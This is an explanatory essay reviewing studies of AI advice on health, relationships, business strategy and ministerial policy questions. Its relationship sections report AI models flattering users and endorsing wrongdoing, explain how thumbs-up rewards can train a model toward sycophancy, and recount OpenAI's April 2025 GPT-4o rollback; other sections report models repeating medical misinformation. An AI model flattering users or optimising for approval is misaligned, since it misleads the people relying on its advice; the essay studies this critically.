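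The AI also did better than doctors who read the same conversations. For 517 users who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, independent clinicians wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses, and other clinicians scored all the lists without knowing who wrote them. When only one of the two lists contained the right diagnosis, it was the AI's about 72% of the time (odds ratio 2.56).

This is the strongest result in favour of AI advice here, because the symptoms were real and the sample was large. But the doctors had to rely on someone else's conversation, and couldn't ask questions or examine anyone. The "right" diagnosis was whatever the user said a healthcare provider had told them, and only 1,228 users reported one. The researchers worked at Google, which makes the model. They scored the AI's list, whereas the Oxford team scored what people concluded after talking to an AI.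 A user could pick the wrong illness from a good list, so the 72% to 78% isn't comparable with the 35%.

### What the answers get wrong

In a study that Penn State researchers presented in June 2026, nine physicians assessed 212 chatbot answers to everyday medical questions, and 76.2% were accurate, according to Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*. The answers were best on pregnancy and on ear, nose and throat problems, and worst in internal medicine, neurology and dermatology. However, they came from old models. The 34 participants collected them in autumn 2024 from ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama3-8b, according to the preprint, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025). The questions may not be typical, because the participants were in a competition with prizes for the most accurate answers and one for the most harmful.

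The researchers also gave the models extra training on medical textbooks, guidelines and research papers. A panel of seven doctors and trainees preferred the original versions of Gemini and Llama, and had no significant preference between the versions of ChatGPT. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the Oxford trial, thinks lack of medical knowledge isn't the main problem, and these results fit his view.

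Other studies report much worse figures, partly because they set harder or stranger tests:

- AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describes a *BMJ Open* study that put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Experts rated nearly 20% of the answers highly problematic. But CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the researchers had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation.
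- The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok jumped to conclusions on 29 textbook cases and were wrong 80% of the time. The Oxford models were right about 95% of the time on written cases, so the result must depend heavily on what a study asks for and how it scores the answers.
- In one study, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of the test, such as making the model choose from fixed options, accounts for part of this. It doesn't claim that ordinary conversation would solve the problem.

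Omissions may be more dangerous than false statements, because a reader has no wrong sentence to notice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results against physicians' lists of what a good answer should contain. The summaries earned 38.2% of the points. Of the points they lost for accuracy, 89% were for missing content and 11% for errors. Summaries that cited no sources scored about as well as those that did, so citations were a poor guide to quality. Automatic checks may not help much either, since AI graders in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) were hardly better than chance at telling complete medical answers from incomplete ones.

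Google's AI summaries also make it harder to compare chatbots with search engines. If researchers repeated the Oxford trial now, many people in the search group would read AI advice too.

### False claims in a doctor's style

A chatbot can also repeat other people's mistakes. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2026, Omar and colleagues gave AI models false medical claims from several sources to see whether the models would accept them. According to Live Science, the models accepted 9% of the claims in casual, Reddit-style language and 46% of those in formal clinical language. One of the clinical claims, in a hospital note, was that patients with bleeding in the gullet should drink cold milk. The models were less likely to accept a claim when it came with a bad argument, such as that everyone knows it works.

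*Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, says they took health myths from Reddit but inserted made-up recommendations into real hospital discharge notes. This suggests that the casual and clinical versions contained different claims, although Live Science says the claims were exactly the same. If they did differ, the gap may be partly due to the myths being more familiar or more obviously false, and not only to the wording.

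Accounts of the study's size differ too. Live Science and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) both give 20 models, and Live Science gives 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai gives nine models and over a million prompts. A news article, *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media*, lists versions of ChatGPT, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, so today's leading assistants may do better than the average.

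*When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models often went along with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. This matters to a patient who pastes a discharge letter into a chatbot and asks what to do next. If the letter contains a mistake, the chatbot may repeat it in a clear, polite explanation instead of pointing it out.

### Whether readers can tell

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied how people without medical training judge such answers. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT, answer them as well. Four physicians checked the AI's answers, which the researchers then sorted into 56% of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy. Three groups of about 100 people each judged a selection. In the first group,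 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. The second group rated the answers without knowing where they came from:

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy, out of 5 | Would follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors'. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. The doctors' answers on the website were often terse and full of typing errors, which may have reduced participants' trust in them.

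The title says that people trust AI too much, but these participants trusted the text without knowing that an AI had written it. In the third group, where each person saw a randomly chosen label, people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they were labelled "Doctor" than when they were labelled "AI". Some of the inaccurate answers may also have been better than that name implies. The physicians who rated them knew that an AI had written them, and an answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians rated it "Maybe" or worse. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

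The study does show that people found it hard to notice faults that physicians could see. A small experiment with newer models suggests the same. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians found clear differences between the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

Americans seem to be growing more confident that they can tell true information from false when it comes from AI chatbots. In 2024, KFF, a health research organisation, found that 56% of adults were not confident they could do this. In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults, 56% were confident they could do it with health information from chatbots, as were 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly (KFF, 2026). The two questions may have been worded differently, so the size of the change is uncertain.

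### What people do with the advice

In KFF's polls, the share of American adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in 2024 to 29% in 2026. News reports also give a figure of 40 million a day for ChatGPT, but they disagree on whether that is the number of health questions or the number of people asking them. Only OpenAI could count either, and it sells a health product, so KFF's polls are a safer guide.

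In a poll of 1,343 adults, KFF (2026) found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. People who trust AI may be more likely to use it, or using it may make them trust it. If use builds trust, that wouldn't show that the advice was good, since the MIT participants also trusted answers that physicians had marked down.

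Most users said speed was a major reason for asking AI. Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as a healthcare provider's, about the same share as said they couldn't afford a provider (19%). Of those who asked about their physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who asked about their mental health.

For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and Bickmore asked people whether they had followed chatbots' health advice. They surveyed 297 online workers in May 2024, 63 of whom had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for health information in the past year.

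| Source | Followed the advice | Checked it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Health websites | 65% | 31% |
| Search engines | 63% | 49% |
| Health apps | 59% | 11% |
| Health forums | 58% | 23% |
| Social media | 50% | 36% |
| AI chatbots | 48% | 19% |
| Voice assistants | 42% | 13% |

People followed chatbots less often than any other source except voice assistants. Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 followed the advice, but with so small a sample the true share could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 61%. Yun and Bickmore describe this behaviour as cautious, which is partly true, but only 12 users checked the advice, so at least 18 followed it without checking. Many had asked about diet or fitness, where following a poor tip may do little harm. We also can't tell from the survey whether users followed the good advice and ignored the bad.

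### Newer models, and the link with mathematics

There seems to be no published randomised trial yet in which members of the public use a 2026 model for medical advice. The Oxford participants used models from 2024, and Google's study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also several generations old. Newer studies often use simulated patients instead of real ones. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a test of an AI that decides how urgently patients need care, GPT-5.2 powers the main tool, the simulated patient and an automated judge. Salisbury warns that chatbots do much better with simulated patients than with real ones. So nobody knows whether a current assistant would help the public more than a search engine does, though it might if it asks better questions.

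No study seems to have tested whether an AI's success in maths or coding makes people trust its medical advice. The closest evidence is a set of correlations in Yun and Bickmore's survey. People with a better opinion of AI in general were more likely to use chatbots for health (0.36), slightly more likely to follow health advice they found online (0.13), and slightly less likely to check it (−0.13). Headlines about mathematics may improve people's opinion of AI, but so may many other things, and the survey didn't cover what shaped those opinions.

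A model's maths score is some evidence of how it will do on medical exams, since the two are strongly correlated in Ilić and Gignac's data. But all three models in the Oxford trial already had the knowledge to name the condition. If the programmer wakes with a sudden headache, she can't tell from her assistant's record in mathematics whether it will ask how quickly the pain came on.

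## Advice on relationships and moral choices

Marriage advice is harder to check than a diagnosis. A programmer who asks an AI assistant whether to leave her marriage never sees how the other choice would have turned out, and the assistant hears only her side. Even without those two problems, people would disagree about what a good outcome is. If she leaves and is happier but her children are less happy, her sister and her mother-in-law may disagree about whether the advice was good, even if both have the facts right.

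Many people ask AI for relationship advice. When Anthropic sorted about 38,000 requests to Claude for personal guidance, relationships came third, behind health (27%) and careers (26%). Only 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though others may have done so without saying. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI. That figure comes from a survey called Singles in America, so it may not hold for married people.

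### Taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user says. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's statement but affirms what they did.

The researchers put three sets of questions and statements to 11 models. According to their 2025 preprint, they ran these tests between March and August 2025, and the models included GPT-5. For most of the material, an AI grader decided whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers then calculated

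$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{endorsing replies}}{\text{endorsing replies} + \text{disapproving replies}}$$

| What the models responded to | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document | No figure | 47% |

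The paper describes the first gap as "48% higher", but its chart shows that this means 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%, which puts the models at about 87%.

The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable" and described it as unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

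The Reddit comparison makes people look stricter than they are. The human rate is zero only because the researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Any one person would sometimes disagree with that verdict. The models also had to answer those posts with only a verdict, which isn't how assistants normally give advice. In the first row, a typical model took a clear position on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests, and the rate excludes the rest. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they counted unclear replies in other ways, and when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead of Reddit's.

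### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people in two experiments in which 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute. Participants didn't know that Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that took one side or the other.

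| Effect of endorsement, compared with criticism | Imagined disputes | Participants' own disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and trusted the AI more after reading them. They often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair".

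These experiments had no neutral adviser. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the critical AI to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so part of the difference between the groups may come from that AI's criticism rather than the other AI's flattery. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own disputes, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

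*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one and gave a more reassuring result. It tested 1,099 people after a single conversation about a conflict. Those who had talked to the flattering AI didn't blame the other person more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng's study measured different things, so flattery could still make people less willing to apologise, but the effect is probably smaller than Cheng's comparison with a hostile adviser suggests.

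### How approval can reward worse advice

Suppose a developer trains an assistant partly on whether users press the thumbs-up button:

1. A user describes a quarrel, and the assistant tells her that she was right. She feels better and presses thumbs-up.
2. The developer adds her approval to the reward, and training makes similar replies more probable.
3. The developer tries the new version on a small group of users, who like it better than the old one.
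4. Nobody records what became of the quarrel, so the developer has no data to set against the higher ratings.

Whether this makes advice worse depends on how much the approval counts. Suppose the reward combines a careful grader's score for the quality of the advice, $q$, with the share of users who approve of it, $u$:

$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,u$$

A balanced reply scores 0.7 for quality, and 60% of users approve of it. A flattering reply scores 0.5, and 90% approve. If $w$, the weight given to approval in the reward, is below 0.4, the balanced reply gets the higher reward. If $w$ is 0.5, the flattering reply gets 0.70 and the balanced one 0.65, so training favours flattery. Approval then rises from 60% towards 90% while quality falls from 0.7 towards 0.5, and a developer who measures only approval would conclude that the training had been very successful.

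According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests, which cover mathematics and coding as well as behaviour, generally looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and completed the release on 25 April. Three days later it began restoring the old version, and it has since called the decision to launch "the wrong call". OpenAI described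 its explanation as an early assessment, so we don't know how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data alone.

Users can prefer a flattering AI without thinking it gives better advice. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer can't tell from a single thumbs-up whether the user felt understood or found the advice useful.

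Ratings can also be misleading when advice seriously harms someone's judgement. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, which found rare cases where Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Those people at first rated the conversations positively.

### What newer models do

The best available figures for 2026 models come from Anthropic. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others, and users pushed back most often about relationships.

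Anthropic then invented relationship problems that reproduced this pressure and had Claude write two replies to each. Another copy of Claude graded the replies against Anthropic's written principles, so they were judged by a model from the same company instead of by the user's approval. Claude Opus 4.7, which had this training, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too. When someone asked whether their texts were clingy, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described elsewhere in the conversation.

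The improvement may be real, but the test has weaknesses. Anthropic used conversations in which earlier models had already failed, which may exaggerate a new model's improvement. Claude models did the grading, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the change came from the new training. The 25% can't be compared with Cheng's 87%, because Cheng counted any explicit endorsement of a user's action, even when it was deserved.

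### Sounding wise

People seem to think highly of AI advice on moral questions. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Americans rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts also ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit, including for effectiveness. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a more capable model doesn't always give advice that readers prefer.

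All these raters judged the advice by reading it. Nobody followed it and reported back, so "effectiveness" here means how effective the advice looked. Expert ratings still have some value, since an expert may spot a dangerous suggestion that a layperson would miss. But the ratings can't show that the person with the problem would have done better with the AI's advice than with Appiah's.

Inconsistency is a fault in moral advice that people can detect without an agreed moral standard. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked an early ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. People who read only one of its answers, and so could not notice the inconsistency, tended to move towards that answer even when they knew it came from a chatbot.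 Most thought they would have judged the same way without it.

### Following people afterwards

Only a few studies have checked on people after they received advice. The largest, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice. Even for the most serious problems, the figure was 62%.

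But 59.5% of the control group also said they followed the chatbot's advice, so the high figure partly reflects how readily people say yes, or how easy many suggestions were to follow. The 16-point difference is a better measure of the influence of personal advice. People followed the chatbot's advice slightly more often when it had personal information about them (77.7% compared with 73.6%).

The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. That is an average, so the advice could have helped some people and hurt others. The researchers didn't compare the AI with a counsellor or a friend, and they blocked the few replies that their software flagged as harmful. Still, the result shows that many people can follow advice without ending up measurably happier.

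Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which most of them had 12 conversations with an AI about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship. People who talked to a flattering AI found it more helpful, and felt more inclined to act on its advice, than people who talked to a neutral one. Although they rated the AI as more helpful, by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent as much time with others as before. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations. That benefit faded over time, and the users' emotional and social health did not improve.

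### Whether a technical reputation matters

A small study suggests that an AI's technical record may be relevant here, even though people usually trust algorithms less with subjective tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an AI agent for five tasks and rate their trust in it out of 5. The highest average, 3.95, was for comparing three internship offers and recommending one. Finding a payment deadline in a folder scored 3.90, and writing and sending an email to a professor scored 3.10.

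One student giving one rating a point higher would account for the gap between the top two tasks. The gap between advice and email is more reliable. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students trusted the recommendation because they could reject it, whereas the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. The offers were invented, and the students had a list of priorities to compare them against, so the task was much easier to check than a decision about a marriage. All the students had used ChatGPT and most had used AI coding tools, but the researchers didn't test whether that experience affected their trust.

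In one of Cheng's experiments, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply changed their views of the dispute just as much. An AI's medal in mathematics could therefore change how much the programmer says she trusts it without changing how much its advice sways her.

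Reputation could have a less direct effect. In the same experiment, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. If success in mathematics makes an assistant seem impartial, the programmer may mistake its repetition of her own account of the marriage for an independent judgement. However, Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity but didn't vary it, and people may call an adviser objective because it agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who already trusted AI advice were no more affected by flattery than anyone else.

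## Business strategy and management decisions

Suppose the programmer's firm gives its developers an AI assistant, and they seem to finish more work. The chief executive is impressed and asks the same assistant whether to expand into Poland. Between the code and the expansion lie several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The model does well on coding tests.
2. Programmers get more done with it.
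3. Other employees write better plans and reports with it.
4. Managers who consult it choose better strategies.
5. The firm makes more money as a result.

Benchmarks provide plenty of evidence about how AI performs on coding tests, but it is harder to establish whether AI helps programmers get more done. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster and afterwards still believed the tools had saved them time, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools than without them. The trial dates from 2025, and newer tools may well speed programmers up, but a firm that only asks its developers how much time they save could still get the wrong answer.

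### Consultants with GPT-4

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied plans and recommendations written by 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The 2023 experiment used GPT-4, then the most capable model. About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 tasks such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The others advised the chief executive of an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training in how to use it.

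| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: grade, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The researchers and BCG designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The result therefore shows what can happen when AI misleads a strategist, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. The study included only one such case, the consultants were early in their careers, and a current model might well notice what GPT-4 missed.

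The coherence scores are likely to matter for longer. The graders didn't know the right answer and preferred AI-assisted recommendations even among the wrong ones. Without AI, right answers averaged 6.0 for coherence and wrong ones 5.3. GPT-4 raised the scores of wrong answers by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, so a wrong answer written with AI probably read better than a right answer written without it. This comparison is rough because only about 20 of the unaided consultants were wrong.

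Graders also judged the shoe tasks by reading the answers, and nobody made or sold the shoes. GPT-4 would have looked successful in the brand case too if coherence had been the only measure. A board that judges strategy papers by how well they are argued could easily mistake a coherent but wrong recommendation for a good one.

Consultants who had training as well as GPT-4 gave the right recommendation less often than those who had only GPT-4, although the difference could be due to chance. McGlauflin (2023), reporting on the study for Fortune, attributed the difference to overconfidence.

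### Small businesses in Kenya

A better plan doesn't necessarily bring in more money. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues measured revenues and profits directly after randomly giving some Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business assistant built on GPT-4. According to an earlier draft, the experiment involved 640 entrepreneurs and lasted five months. In that draft, the researchers justify the experiment by arguing that running a business involves countless open-ended problems, so studies of well-defined writing tasks are a poor guide to whether AI will help.

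One study found that an AI assistant had no clear effect on entrepreneurs' business performance on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

A summary of the team's article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), states the 15% gain without the "may". It also says the weaker entrepreneurs followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. That is plausible, but they may also have had less money to carry out good advice, or been less able to recover from a failed experiment.

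Among the BCG consultants who worked on the shoe, the weaker half gained most from GPT-4. They could hand in much of what it wrote, and graders liked the result. The entrepreneurs had to choose among suggestions and live with the consequences, as would a chief executive asking about Poland. Chief executives whose firms are struggling may want advice most and be worst at choosing which of it to follow.

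### Executives and the price of Nvidia

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested whether ChatGPT improves managers' forecasts. They showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of the chip-maker Nvidia's recent share prices and asked each to predict the price a month later. Half could then question ChatGPT while the other half talked to colleagues, after which everyone could revise their forecast.

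*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by about $5. They also became overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their old ones. Executives who talked to colleagues instead became more cautious and more accurate.

The accuracy finding is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because they all made predictions about the same share in the same month. If Nvidia had soared, the optimists would have done better. But there is evidence that language models are too optimistic about shares in general. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that the models' forecasts extrapolate recent trends too strongly, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse.

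In Green's research, the models saw ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen stocks from the last century, then predicted the next month's return (Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, 2026). Their predictions averaged about 2%, while the actual average was 1.12%. Compounded over a year, those returns come to 27% and 14%. The models also gave too narrow a range of outcomes, mainly because they underestimated how well the best stocks would do.

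Someone who relied on such forecasts would become more optimistic and more certain, as the executives did. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest another cause, ChatGPT's authoritative and highly detailed answers. Both may have contributed.

AI has done better in other tests of business judgement. Heise's *AI as boss* describes a University of Cambridge experiment in which ChatGPT-4o made strategic decisions itself. It beat human decision-makers on many key metrics but handled unexpected events badly. Like GPT-4, it is now an old model, so its results are a poor guide to what a current assistant would do.

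### A program that ran and a conclusion that didn't follow

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) used a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a program that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, as noted in the instructions, so participants had to invent a substitute measure.

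Left to itself, the AI tended to build the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, it might count everyone who sends few emails as a leaver, then use email counts to predict who will leave. Such a program can be over 90% accurate when tested against the substitute and still be no use for predicting who leaves. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. None of the 11 noticed it, although four were experts by the study's measure.

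A firm could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Because the code runs and scores well on its own test, a manager might use it to decide whom to offer a pay rise. But the score is no evidence that the people it picks were about to leave.

Before the task, participants answered four questions about how far they trusted AI and how comfortable they were delegating work to it. Those with higher scores were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not rate their work significantly more valid or complete. With only 20 participants, the true correlation with confidence could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Graders could judge validity for only 17, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation between trust and validity. Trust and confidence were also self-rated, and participants who trusted AI more tended to rate their own expertise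 higher (0.51), which may account for some of their confidence.

In a study by Ma and colleagues, participants who left more decisions to the AI finished more of the task but understood less of what they had made. The seven who understood their work best completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding could be scored. A firm that rewards finished reports may therefore reward people who can't defend them. However, the study covered one short data-analysis task at one company and involved no strategic decisions, and the researchers describe their findings as "hypothesis-generating".

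### How a better model can lower output

Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to work out what happens when employees overrate an AI. A worker has $C$ hours to spend on projects. Each project takes $t_0$ hours to set up, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends $t$ hours checking and correcting the result. The expected number of successful projects is

$$\left(1 - e^{-\alpha s - t}\right)\frac{C}{t + t_0}$$

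Here $s$ is the size of the AI, and $\alpha$ is how much size helps with this kind of work. The fraction is the number of projects the worker gets through, and the part in brackets is the chance that each succeeds. More checking raises that chance but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows $s$ but has to guess $\alpha$, and will check too little if the guess is too high.

Suppose a worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. The worker overestimates $\alpha$ by the same factor in the two middle rows of the table, so the only real change between them is that the firm has bought a better model.

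| AI | AI is right on its own | Worker's belief | Checking per project | Projects attempted | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.15 hours | 47 | 32 |
| Weaker, overrated | 16% | 29% | 0.61 hours | 62 | 34 |
| Stronger, overrated | 30% | 50% | None | 100 | 30 |
| Stronger, judged correctly | 30% | 30% | 0.60 hours | 63 | 38 |

The stronger AI is right nearly twice as often as the weaker one, but the worker stops checking it and ends up with fewer successes than with no AI at all. The firm loses more than the worker because it pays for the AI on all 100 projects, including the 70 that fail. The problem disappears once the AI is good enough. If it were right 70% of the time, the worker would be correct not to check it and would have 70 successes. A worker who underrates the AI also wastes some of its value, but in this model a stronger AI never lowers that worker's number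 of successes.

Qi and Wang suggest that strong benchmark results may lead people to expect similar gains on many untested tasks. Here, that would mean applying the $\alpha$ from coding to strategy. This is an assumption, and they present no new data on how often firms do it. They also assume in their model that more checking always makes success more likely, which is reasonable for code with good tests. But another week spent rereading the assistant's analysis of the Polish expansion may add nothing, and some of Ma's participants read the AI's work closely without finding what was wrong with it.

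Some firms encourage this overconfidence. Qi and Wang cite press reports of employers who judge staff partly by how much they use AI, which rewards people for relying on it whether or not it helps. They also mention the payments company Klarna, which publicised a chatbot that could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents and later brought people back into the process. Other workers avoid AI tools, either because they trust them too little or because they have good reasons to. In a 2026 report by WalkMe, a software company, 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the task by hand.

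Experience may not correct these beliefs. Qi and Wang cite work by De Véricourt and Gurkan on "verification bias", which arises because decision-makers usually learn whether an AI was right only when they follow its recommendation. A chief executive who rejects an AI's advice to enter Poland won't learn whether it was right.

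## Ministers and officials who consult chatbots

Unlike a programmer who asks a chatbot about her husband, a minister who asks one about policy has a department full of specialists who can tell her whether the answer is any good. But her decisions affect millions of people who had no say in whether she used a chatbot. In the best-documented cases, politicians have seldom mentioned AI's technical achievements as a reason to trust it. They usually gave other reasons for using it, or none.

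### Britain and Sweden

In March 2025, *New Scientist* revealed that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice. The magazine had obtained his records under freedom of information law, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions he asked in his official role. He asked which podcasts to appear on, which of them had the most listeners, and, twice, what digital inclusion means. He also asked for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. Only one question was about policy. He asked why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI.

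ChatGPT listed ten plausible reasons, including cost, lack of skills and worries about regulation, and suggested remedies such as grants and training. But the answer gave no sources or figures and didn't rank the reasons by importance. A minister with a limited budget needs that ranking, because a grant won't do much for a firm where nobody knows how to use AI. The answer about podcast audiences had a similar but more obvious gap. It named two prominent programmes without identifying which had more listeners.

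The records show that Kyle asked a chatbot about policy while he was a minister, but not how far he trusted the answers or whether they influenced any policy. They cover only his official questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused to release the full history because separating official from personal use would have cost more than the £600 limit for such requests.

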